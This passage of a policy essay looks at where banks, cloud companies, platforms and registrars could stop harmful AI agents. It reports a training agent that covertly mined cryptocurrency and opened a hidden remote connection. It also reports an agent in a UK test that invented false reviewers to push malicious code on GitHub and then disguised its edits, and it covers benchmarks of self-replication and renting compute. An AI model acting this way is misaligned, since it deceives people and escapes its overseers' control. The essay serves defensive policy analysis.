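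Companies selling similar products are more open about the human behind the agent. Bank of Bots, an American start-up, announced what it called the first loan to an AI agent. The agent applied, signed with its own key and received the money in a crypto wallet, but its human operator had completed the identity check, according to The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents*. Meow, a financial technology company, lets an agent form a company, open an account and issue a card within one conversation. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) tells customers that by default the agent can't move money on its own, and that they set the limits. Archetype, an investment fund, concedes in *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* that the US central bank won't soon recognise agents as financial actors in their own right.

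For now, a person or a firm is responsible for each agent's account. If that person loses interest, the agent can keep spending within whatever limits they set. Bank of Bots wants to offer credit to agents that run out of money so they can keep working. Running out of money is one of the few things that would stop an unattended agent, and credit would delay it.

The named person may also be false. *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings* (Pape, 2026) describes an $11 million fraud in which people altered or invented records in the state's business registry, then opened accounts at about 30 financial institutions in the names of businesses that were due to receive payments. Eight people pleaded guilty, so the accounts did leave a trail. But each institution could have refused the applicants and instead accepted them, because the public record it relied on was wrong. An agent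 that can form companies cheaply could make many more such applications, and some would probably succeed.

### Harms that must spend, must collect or need neither

Denton's first premise, that agents can't act at a meaningful scale without money, is plausible for an agent that trades. But the computer worm in the laboratory experiment took control of 70% of its network without making a payment. What a payment check can prevent depends on whether the harm requires the operator to spend money, to collect it, or neither.

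An operator must spend money if the activity requires something he doesn't have and can't steal, such as a hired person's work or a specialised material. Refusing the payment could then prevent the harm, but the purchase looks ordinary. A bank sees $300 go to an electronics shop or a freelance website, and thousands of customers make the same payment for legitimate reasons. The seller knows more than the bank about what the buyer ordered and why, so payments are more useful for tracing or capping such activity than for recognising it. A spending cap also has little effect if the one thing the agent needs is cheap.

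Fraud, extortion and the sale of illegal material require the operator to collect money, which exposes him more than making a purchase, since he can pay from an account that he uses only once. To collect, he has to give victims or customers an address or account that works long enough to receive their money, and a complaint from one of them can lead a bank to all the others. The spam shops in the earlier study had this problem, and it made their banks the hardest part of the business to replace.

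Whether blocking a payment prevents the harm depends on the type of crime. In a payment scam, the victim's loss is the transfer itself. If an agent clones a daughter's voice to persuade her father to send $5,000, his bank can hold the transfer or the receiving bank can block the account, and either step saves the money. If he pays in bitcoin, the exchange where he buys the coins is usually his last protection. Blocking a ransom payment denies the attacker the reward but doesn't undo the harm already done.

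Many operators need both to make and to receive payments. Jet Night, the service that resold stolen access to AI models, had to collect subscriptions from its customers, but its most expensive input, the model access, was stolen. Checks on its purchases would therefore have missed most of its costs, but all of its income could have been checked.

Espionage, sabotage, harassment and the private production of abusive images may involve no payment in either direction, so a bank could follow every rule Denton proposes and never encounter the agent.

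## Rented computing power

An agent needs a processor for as long as it runs, even if it never makes or receives a payment itself. An operator who doesn't own a suitable processor usually rents one from a cloud company, which lets customers run their own software on its servers and charges by the hour. Regulators call this infrastructure as a service. It looks like a promising chokepoint because the company can stop the agent by switching off the machine.

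### Which agents have to rent

Whether a cloud company's refusal would stop an agent depends on why its operator rents computing power. Someone who wants to run a model with a trillion parameters needs at least seven data-centre processors, which few people own. If every cloud company refused, they could run a smaller model on their own graphics card, with worse results. They could also pay a hosting company to run the large model, though that company could monitor their prompts.

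Other operators rent computing power because they want a large volume of output. A fraudster who holds a thousand conversations at once needs more output than a home graphics card can produce. He doesn't need a thousand times the hardware that one conversation requires, because a server can process many requests to the same model together. If he held only a few conversations at a time, he wouldn't need to rent.

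An unattended agent with no hardware of its own depends on rented machines much more than a human operator does, because its only alternative is to break into someone else's. If it loses its only server, it stops running and cannot look for another, as an operator could from a laptop. To survive the closure of one account, it needs a second copy running elsewhere, and it has to pay for that copy too.

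### What an unattended agent would have to earn

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a 2024 forum post, Segerie argued that an agent can keep itself running indefinitely if it earns enough without help to rent a processor, for example $1 an hour for a processor that costs $1 an hour. If it earns more, it can rent more processors and copy itself onto them. Segerie, then at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, worried that such an agent would become like an endemic virus, even if the number of copies eventually levelled off.

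The monthly sum is simple, since an average month has 730 hours:

monthly rent = number of processors × price per processor-hour × 730

A standard AI server, or node, has eight processors and so uses 5,840 processor-hours a month. With 80 GB on each processor, it can hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. The $1 price was an illustration. Real prices depend on the chip, the seller and the contract length, so the table shows how the rent changes with the price.

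| Assumed price per processor-hour | One processor | One node of eight | Three nodes, enough for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $730 | $5,840 | $17,520 |
| $2 | $1,460 | $11,680 | $35,040 |
| $4 | $2,920 | $23,360 | $70,080 |

At $1, an agent on one node has to earn $8 an hour around the clock to cover rent, before paying for storage, accounts or a spare copy. If it sold company reports at $20 each, it would need 292 sales a month. Customers for such agents are still scarce. The payments that Hodge's looser test attributed to agents totaled about $1.9 million over sixteen months, enough to rent roughly twenty nodes at this price throughout that period. Crime covers the rent more easily, since two frauds a month of $5,000 each would pay for a node at $1 and leave more than $4,000.

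Some ways of earning money can't work for long on rented hardware. If mining cryptocurrency on a processor reliably brought in more than the rent, its owner would mine with it instead of renting it out, so mining makes sense mainly on machines that somebody else pays for. Reselling a model's raw output can't work for long either, because hosting companies already do that and buy their computing power in bulk. An agent that rents hardware therefore has to add something the machine's owner can't easily add, or do something the owner won't do.

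Growth is harder than survival. An agent that earned 10% more than its rent and spent the whole surplus on more processors would double in size in seven to eight months. This assumes that each new copy earns as much as the first, but the copies would compete for the same customers or victims.

A short job costs much less. Ten hours on an eight-GPU node at $1 per GPU-hour costs $80, so the price will rarely deter an operator who needs a large model for one night.

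### What the cloud company can see

A cloud company knows a customer's account details and payment method, which machines the customer has rented, and for how long. It can usually measure how heavily the machines are used, and it can see which network addresses they contact and how much data they exchange. It doesn't normally look at the customer's files or running programs. Customers rely on this when they keep medical records and trade secrets on rented servers, and they can encrypt what they store.

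These records show that somebody is running something computationally demanding, but not whether it serves a travel agency or a fraud. The company can notice attacks more easily, as an internet provider can, because attacks can leave patterns in the traffic.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an open-source agent model called ROME, describes a case in which network traffic revealed what an agent was doing. ROME's developers were training it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The agent could run code in a restricted environment on Alibaba Cloud servers. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which filters traffic to and from the servers, reported a burst of violations. Something on the training servers was probing the internal network and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

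The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, so the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one episode, it had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address, through which someone could have controlled the server remotely. It had also diverted processors from training to mining. None of this was in the agent's instructions or necessary for its tasks.

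ROME didn't rent the processors it mined with, so no check on new customers would have applied. The firewall worked because mining software has to communicate with other computers in a recognisable way. An agent that used the same processors only to run more copies of a model might have produced no unusual network traffic.

The warning also reached people who wanted to stop the agent. The developers had the training records that explained the alarm, and they responded by building training data to discourage such behaviour. A malicious operator would ignore the same warning about his own agent, and a warning about an unattended agent might go to an inbox nobody reads. In both cases the cloud company itself would have to act, knowing only that a paying customer's server was sending odd traffic.

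### What an identity check would add

American cloud companies do not all collect the same information before opening an account, though they normally ask for an email address and a payment method. Commenters told the US Commerce Department this when it consulted on identity checks, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), by the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

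A know-your-customer (KYC) duty would add a verified name to the provider's records, which would help most after an attack. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that foreign hackers used American servers to steal data and spy, then moved quickly to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record their customers' identities, so investigators had nobody to ask. If each new account required an identity check, moving would take longer and give investigators more records to follow.

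Some commenters doubted this because experienced hackers know how to avoid identity checks. The objection is weaker for an unattended agent, which would have trouble opening each new account, though it would not have trouble keeping a server that its former operator had already rented.

### Whom the American rules target

The United States has spent almost six years working on rules about who may rent its computing power. An executive order in January 2021 told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on cloud companies' foreign customers. A second order, in October 2023, added reports on foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department's January 2024 proposal combined the two. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* explains that American cloud companies would have had to track the identities of all their customers, verify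 those of foreign ones, and make their foreign resellers run similar programmes. The department could also have restricted accounts for particular foreign customers or whole countries with a record of abuse.

The proposal has not become binding. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, listed it as not yet enacted in a version based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the reports about large models.

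The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) reached the Senate in September 2024 but did not become law. A new version passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Both bills address a gap in export law. The law covers the shipment of a chip, but the Commerce Department had held that renting out the chip's computing power was not an export. Chinese companies could therefore rent, in a third country, processors they weren't allowed to buy. Cloud companies had relied on the department's view for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

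The House bill would let the department control access to restricted items by any "foreign person" over a network connection, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The narrower Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), covers only governments, companies and people linked to listed countries such as China, and only uses that the department finds seriously dangerous. Its examples include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, training one that evades human control through deception, and gaining access to tools designed mainly for offensive hacking. The hacking example could cover an agent that uses rented processors to attack someone, but only if the customer was linked to a listed country and the processors were on the export-control list.

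Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* reported that the Senate had still not passed the bill on 17 November 2026. By then the Commerce Department had acted without it. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its Bureau of Industry and Security announced an interim rule, effective 19 November, against renting computing power to get round the export restrictions. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had earlier supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. A data centre that objects to the rule could cite that support as evidence that the bureau lacked the authority to issue it.

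Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, an export-control measure of chip speed, in one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 processors, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

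An agent on one node uses about 1% of that amount. A Chinese company could rent more than ninety such nodes in one data centre before the threshold applied. Renting enough to reach the threshold would cost almost $550,000 a month at $1 per processor-hour. An American or French fraudster could rent any amount, because the rule doesn't apply to them.

| Measure | Customers it targets | Use it targets | Position in early December 2026 |
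|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification proposal of 2024 | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Any rental, with extra reports on training large models | Never made binding |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign customers, or only those tied to listed countries in the Senate text | Use of export-controlled chips | Passed by the House in January |
| Interim rule of November 2026 | Companies based in China and other embargoed countries, or in Macau | More than about 750 H100-class processors | In force, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
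| AI Overwatch Act | Chinese AI companies | Use of advanced chips in foreign data centres | Cleared for inclusion in the annual defence bill |

The last measure may strengthen the legal basis for regulating remote access. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the measure to a defence bill that has passed every year for half a century.

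Only the 2024 proposal would have covered a small agent, and only if the customer was foreign. The others are meant to keep Chinese companies from assembling enough chips to train or run advanced models. However, the interim rule requires chip suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and who owns them, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that missing information counts as a warning sign the supplier must resolve. Data centres that build such checks for large customers could extend them to small ones for less than it would cost to build them from scratch, though the rule doesn't require this.

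### Marketplaces for other people's processors

Customers can also rent computing power through a decentralised marketplace, where a website or shared protocol matches them with people and small firms offering their idle processors. Some marketplaces take cryptocurrency, in which case no bank has checked the buyer either.

| What the customer rents | Who holds the machine | Identity normally asked | Who could refuse |
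|---|---|---|---|
| A server from a large cloud company | The company | Email address and payment method, more for some customers | The company |
| A server from a reseller | Usually the cloud company | Whatever the reseller asks | The reseller, or the cloud company if it learns of the abuse |
| A processor on a marketplace run by a company | A stranger, at home or in a small data centre | Often no more than an account and a means of payment | The marketplace or the owner |
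| A processor through a protocol with no central company | A stranger | Often only a crypto wallet | The owner |

The owner of the machine may be able to see more than a large cloud company would choose to look at, because he physically controls it and has no compliance department restricting him. But he has little reason to investigate a paying customer, and may not know whom to tell if he finds something. A rule that relied on such owners would have to apply to thousands of people in many countries.

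The number of processors listed on a marketplace is a poor guide to how useful the marketplace is for running a large model, because many of the processors are single gaming cards. To hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, a customer would need about 25 cards with 24 GB each. If each card were in a different home, every token would have to pass through all 25 in turn. At 40 milliseconds per step, each token would take a second, and an agent would need five minutes to write a 300-token instruction. If each home computer were available 99% of the time, all 25 would be available at once only 78% of the time.

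Scattered cards are therefore a weak substitute for a node, but they work well for small models, since each card can run its own. Some sellers also offer complete data-centre servers and ask few questions. A commenter on Segerie's post reported renting three servers with eight H100s each, the week before commenting, without any identity check. This is one anecdote from 2024, but the 24 processors were among the most sought-after of the time and enough to run a very large model.

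### Whether an agent can rent for itself

If no person is available to open the account, the agent has to do it. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested this skill and the others an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, covered four domains: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. For safety, the institute simulated cloud companies and payment services where it could.

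The institute tested seven leading models. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 when the institute used only their hardest versions. The models were good at navigating cloud companies' websites, choosing a server of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. They were much worse at setting up copies that would keep running. Some results probably understate what the models could do, because they occasionally identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue, or skipped steps that seemed unethical.

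All of the models completely failed one task, which was to pass a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check using a false identity card and a matching selfie. Many of the cards they produced were crude drawings. The AI Security Institute concluded that models would face serious barriers to accessing the traditional financial system without human help. It also expected rapid improvement, because better image generators had come out after the tests. The failure is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

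Cloud companies mostly don't check a customer's identity with a passport and a selfie. The benchmark's task of opening an Amazon cloud account involved verification by email and text message instead. The identity check was required for opening a bank account, which an agent might use to pay for a server. An agent that pays with cryptocurrency or a stolen card may never face that check.

Later evidence suggests that one of the other barriers, installing the model and starting a working copy, is weaker than it seemed. Guan and colleagues' worm usually managed this on machines it already controlled, and an agent that has rented a server must do the same.

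### The argument over cutting agents off

A critic replied to Segerie's post that self-copying agents were an overrated threat. The critic argued that they would live on the fringes of society, constantly have to evade people trying to shut them down, have far less computing power than the leading AI companies, and fall behind. The critic later suggested that although an agent's crimes would be hard to stop, it would be relatively easy to stop the agent from paying for computing power.

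Others doubted that. One replied that governments would have to control everyone who rents a single eight-processor server to cut agents off, because a few of those servers are enough to run a very large model. Another pointed to the many gaming cards and data-centre processors that nobody tracks. An agent with money could get them through intermediaries or front companies. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, some other country might keep looser ones to attract business. A third participant knew of no law that prohibits an autonomous AI from existing if it behaves legally. A cloud company could still end the contract, but might see no reason to lose a customer who pays on time and breaks no rules.

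The critic now has a stronger argument than the one in the original exchange. Thousands of companies rent out processors, but Nvidia supplies most of the advanced ones and can attach conditions to its sales. According to Mint, Nvidia indicated that it would not sell to customers who rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies. Eastland reports that Nvidia will also require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can show where its processors are. A government that wanted rental companies to check small customers could press Nvidia to require it, instead of pursuing each company, though chips already sold would be harder to cover.

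Enforcement has been slow even against large, visible buyers, and an agent renting one server would be a far smaller target, which supports the doubters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. American officials investigated it for months before the case moved to another department in late 2025. The government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in November 2026, after the allegations had become a political scandal.

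Thefts of computing power since 2024 also count against the critic's claim. The worm needed only one data-centre processor for its model, so denying an agent the eight-processor servers in the original argument would no longer be enough to stop it.

The two sides were closer on large operations. The critic expected agents that spent millions of dollars on computing power to attract attention in many ways, as a large criminal organisation does. The participant who listed the untracked processors agreed that the world could shut agents out of most of the supply, and claimed only that eliminating the agents completely would be difficult. At $1 per processor-hour, $1 million a month rents about 1,370 processors, almost twice the number at which the American rule starts to apply to Chinese companies. Renting on that scale is hard to hide from a supplier who has been told to look for it. But somebody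 running fraud or a break-in from a single node is one small customer among many, and no American rule now in force requires the cloud company to identify that customer.

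## Accounts, phone numbers and messaging

Impersonation, persuasion campaigns, harassment and fake reviews cause harm by reaching people. An agent can write the material on a private machine, but other companies usually control the places where people would see it, such as the feeds voters read and the pages where shoppers look at reviews. These harms therefore depend on outside companies more than intrusion does.

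The number of accounts an operator needs depends on the activity. Someone who impersonates a finance director to one employee may need only one convincing phone number. A persuasion campaign or a batch of fake reviews needs many accounts, because it has to look like the work of many independent people. A harasser needs a new account each time the victim blocks the old one. At ten cents an account, a hundred replacements would cost $10. That price won't stop a harasser, so the platform has to recognise that the same person has come back.

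### What services ask for and what they can see

Most large platforms confirm a new account by sending a code to a phone number. The code shows that somebody controls the number at that moment, but not who they are or whether they control a thousand others. Other services ask for different things:

| Service | Usual request at sign-up | What it can observe later | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
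| Social network | Email address or phone code, sometimes a selfie or identity document if something looks suspicious | Posts, contacts, devices, network addresses and timing | The account or a post |
| Encrypted messaging app | Phone code | Volume of messages and users' complaints, but not the content | The account |
| Sender's mail company | Often a phone code | Volume, complaints and usually content | The account |
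| Recipient's mail company | Nothing, since the sender isn't its customer | The sending server's record, content and complaints | Delivery |
| Phone company | Payment details, and in many countries an identity document | Numbers, times and length of calls | The line |
| Shop with customer reviews | Email address or phone code | Whether the reviewer bought the product, and when | The review |

Platforms often learn more from watching an account after sign-up than from the sign-up check. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) notes that dormant accounts produce no content to examine, and that posts designed to attract followers look like ordinary ones. Meta found the operations behind such accounts through coordination between accounts, technical anomalies and tips from partners. An agent that sends one well-written message from one account gives Meta little of this evidence.

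### The price of a verified account

Dealers openly sell phone verifications, using large banks of SIM cards to receive the codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), by a team led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks daily prices in this market for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses four of these at a time, with the others kept in reserve.

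The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

| Verification | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japanese number, all platforms | $4.93 |
| Australian number, all platforms | $3.24 |
| American number, all platforms | $0.26 |
| British number, all platforms | $0.10 |
| Russian number, all platforms | $0.08 |
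| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 |
| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 |
| TikTok or LinkedIn, worldwide | $0.11 |
| X or Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 |

The price of a phone verification is a rough measure of how strong the check is, because an operator must pay that price to get past it. A thousand verifications cost $4,930 with Japanese numbers and $100 with British ones. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification.

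But the listed price doesn't include failed attempts. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If a buyer pays $0.26 for every attempt, a working account costs about $1.24 from the first vendor and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of number, since many platforms now reject the cheap virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk.

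Demand also affects the price. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, though the checks probably hadn't become stricter. Both apps show users the phone number behind an account, so a campaign aimed at Brazilians needs Brazilian numbers, and buyers compete for them.

The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another country's election without most users noticing. Japan's strict rules therefore do little for Japanese Facebook users, because an operator can buy a Russian verification instead. A national rule on SIM cards protects people mainly on services that display the number. When Russia banned third-party registrations, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries. In April 2025 Britain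 became the first European country to legislate against SIM farms, and the index may show whether its law has more effect.

The price also doesn't show how long an account lasts. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, bought fake engagement on seven platforms to test their defences. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 likes, comments and other interactions. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts the centre identified, the highest rate in any of its tests so far. Fake engagement was still cheap and easy to buy.

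Verifying replacement accounts is cheap for operators, even after a mass removal. Meta took down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). At ten cents per verification, replacing them all would cost about $1.1 million, spread over an entire criminal industry. Scammers also lose the conversations and followers attached to established accounts, which are more expensive to replace.

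### Influence operations run by agents

In August 2026 Meta reported that it had removed 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran. They posed as American activists, students and graphic designers, posted political memes and tagged journalists and politicians. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

The following month, a New York Times story described an Iranian campaign with the same kind of personas, the same anti-Republican views and nearly 80,000 followers, so it was probably the same network. *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, a version of that story in the Indian Express, cites American officials and security researchers who said that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on freely downloadable Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents, they said, opened fake accounts and filled them with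 posts. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent this. Meta confirms that the Iranian network used some AI-generated content, but its report doesn't mention agents opening the accounts.

If the officials are right, downstream control worked in this case after the developers had lost control of their models. Meta was able to stop the Iranian operators by closing 35 accounts when the models' developers could not. It acted late, because the accounts had been active during the first half of the year. An earlier Iranian network also lasted for months, reaching Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025 before Meta disrupted it late that year, according to The Record (2026).

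The campaign reached real people, but there is little sign that it changed anyone's mind. Meta described the campaign's reach as "moderate", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The operators also wrote to politicians and news outlets to propose joint content, but none agreed.

An operator can also buy accounts instead of having agents open them. IntelEye, an Israeli company, used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to run accounts on several platforms. One of its founders said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 were active, and that they got limited engagement, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *هل تحوّل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سلاح في حرب النفوذ؟*. The company called the project a safety experiment. Meta said it had removed most of the linked accounts, according to Zee News' *AI से चल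 रहा फेक अकाउंट्स का नेटवर्क!* (2026).

Such campaigns may still be unusual. *More Sophistication, Less Slop* (2026), an analysis by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, found that Russian and Chinese operations on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. Each country kept 5,000 to 11,000 fake accounts active, with no major increase. The contractor concluded that these operators were not widely using agents to create accounts, perhaps because they lacked the skill or because X's defences were good enough.

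Meta says that its detection methods still work against AI-enabled operations because they rely on behaviour and technical traces. But it can judge this only from the networks it has found, and agents may learn to leave fewer traces. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes agents that received a goal and a list of teammates. They wrote their own posts, copied whatever worked for the others and repeated each other's points in different words, which software that looks for identical posts would miss.

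Platforms also lose tips from AI companies when operators run open models privately. Meta found one Russian network, built around a fake research institute, after OpenAI shared information about it.

Some operations reach the public with few social media accounts. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to an Iranian operation that used seven invented journalists to offer articles to real news outlets. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that campaigns which placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. An operator who places stories this way needs little more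 than an email address and an editor who doesn't check the writer's identity.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

On GitHub, a site where programmers share software, anyone can propose a change to a public project, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. In July 2026 an AI agent taking a hacking test tried to pressure a maintainer into accepting malicious code.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

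In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to win approval for its code. One account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the change, and the agent also emailed the developers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. After someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

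AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't know whether or when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. The incident shows that an agent can do this without being told to, but not how often agents would do it in ordinary use.

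GitHub was the account provider best placed to notice the activity. It could see new accounts with no history, one of which endorsed another's proposal, and some traffic from a network that hides users' locations. Each of these has innocent explanations, but together they would have justified holding back the proposal or the endorsement. The email provider had less evidence, because a few messages to programmers about their project look like normal correspondence.

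AISI discovered the activity itself on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour and later told GitHub, which confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. A malicious operator with an open model wouldn't raise such an alarm, so GitHub and the maintainers would be the remaining defences.

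Some agents avoided sign-up checks altogether, as an intruder does by using a stolen credential. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

### Proving that a person is present

A phone code is a weak test because one person can control thousands of numbers. Proof-of-personhood schemes would instead give each person a single credential, which a website could check without learning who the person is. One common design works like this:

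1. An issuer checks that the applicant is a living person who doesn't already have a credential. It might examine an identity document or, like the company behind the World project, scan the person's iris.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
3. When the person joins a website, the phone calculates a pseudonym from the secret and the website's name. It also produces a mathematical proof that the issuer certified the secret.
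4. The website checks the proof and stores the pseudonym.

The calculation has the form

pseudonym = F(secret, website)

where F always gives the same result for the same inputs but doesn't let anyone work backwards to the secret. A person therefore has only one pseudonym on each website and can't open a second account or return after a ban. The pseudonyms on two websites have no visible connection, so the companies can't use them to link a person's accounts.

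Critics object that the scheme moves the privacy risk to the issuer, which has to examine a document, a face or an eye. People can't replace their irises after a data leak. Kenya suspended World's enrolment in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data in 2024. Widespread use would also make it easier for governments to require a credential for every account, and later a real name. People without documents could lose access to much of the internet, and a wrongly banned user couldn't start again.

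Another objection is that people can lend or sell their credentials. A credential proves that somebody once enrolled, but not that the same person is using it now. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a website selling TikTok accounts advertised as having already passed China's real-name check. People may also lend their identity without knowing it. The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 hired local staff in Latin America who apparently believed they were working for a genuine research centre.

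Lending weakens the scheme but doesn't make it useless, because an operator still needs a different person for every account. Suppose people rent out their credentials for $20. Ten thousand accounts would then cost $200,000, compared with $1,000 for verifications at ten cents each. Lenders might charge more, because they would lose access to any website that banned the account. The expense could put a seller of fake reviews out of business, but a state could probably afford it, and it would barely affect someone who needs one account to impersonate one person.

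A platform can't tell from a credential whether its owner has lent it out or is an honest user who lets an agent manage his account, because software uses the credential in both cases. To exclude lenders while admitting honest users, the platform still has to watch what the account does.

### Networks where nobody can close the account

Meta can close an Instagram account because it runs the whole service. Open protocols, by contrast, are published rules that any software can follow to exchange messages, so an operator can run his own server and issue his own accounts.

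| System | Who can close the account | Who can keep its messages from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, X or TikTok | The platform | The platform |
| Email from a mail company | The mail company | The mail company and the recipient's provider |
| Email from the operator's own server | Only the operator | The recipient's provider |
| Mastodon, on someone else's server | That server's administrator | That administrator and the administrators of other servers |
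| Mastodon, on the operator's own server | Only the operator | The administrators of other servers |
| Nostr, where an account is just a cryptographic key | Nobody | Each relay that carries posts, but only for its own users |

Companies can still protect most users of an open protocol, as they do with email. A few large providers host a great many of the world's mailboxes, and each can refuse messages from servers it distrusts. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to prove which domain the messages come from and to keep the share that users report as spam below 0.3%. Messages from a fraudster who ignores these requirements may not arrive.

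Mastodon, a social network made up of thousands of independent servers, relies on volunteers for much of its moderation. Server administrators can block a server that sends abuse, but each must do so separately, and an agent could set up new servers faster than they can react. Nostr has even less central control, because if one relay refuses a user, they can post the same message through another.

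These networks have far fewer users than the big platforms, so an agent trying to sway an election still needs accounts on those platforms. A small network is enough for people who want to exchange illegal material, or for a harasser whose victim uses it. An operator who runs his own mail or Mastodon server still needs a domain name and a connection that other servers can reach, and usually gets both from companies that could refuse him.

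## Domain names, hosting and content delivery

An agent needs its own public address only if other people or machines have to find it. A web browser works without one because it opens a connection to a site and receives the reply over that same connection. An agent that sends messages, fills in forms or probes a company's systems can work the same way, even behind a home router that refuses all incoming connections. Such an agent has no domain name that anyone could take away to stop it.

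| Activity | Who has to find the address | How long the address has to last |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing site that imitates a bank | Everyone who receives the link | Hours or days, until most recipients have read the message |
| Shop or subscription service | New and returning customers | Weeks or months |
| Server that controls malware | The infected machines | As long as the operator wants to direct them |
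| Place where an agent's copies coordinate | The other copies | As long as they work together |
| Break-in, or harassment on someone else's platform | Nobody | No address needed |

Copies of an agent can also often coordinate without an address. In AISI's tests, agents left messages for later agents on GitHub, and the laboratory worm needed no central server. Takedowns therefore mainly affect agents that deal with the public or direct many hijacked machines.

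### Four companies that can switch off a site

Suppose an agent runs a fake bank site at a name ending in .com. Four kinds of company help deliver it to victims. The registry keeps the master list of all names with that ending. The registrar sold the name and holds the customer's account. The hosting company runs the server that stores the pages. Many sites also use a content delivery network, which keeps copies of the pages around the world, passes other requests on to the site's own server and filters out attacks.

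| Company | What it can switch off | How soon this takes effect | Who else may suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
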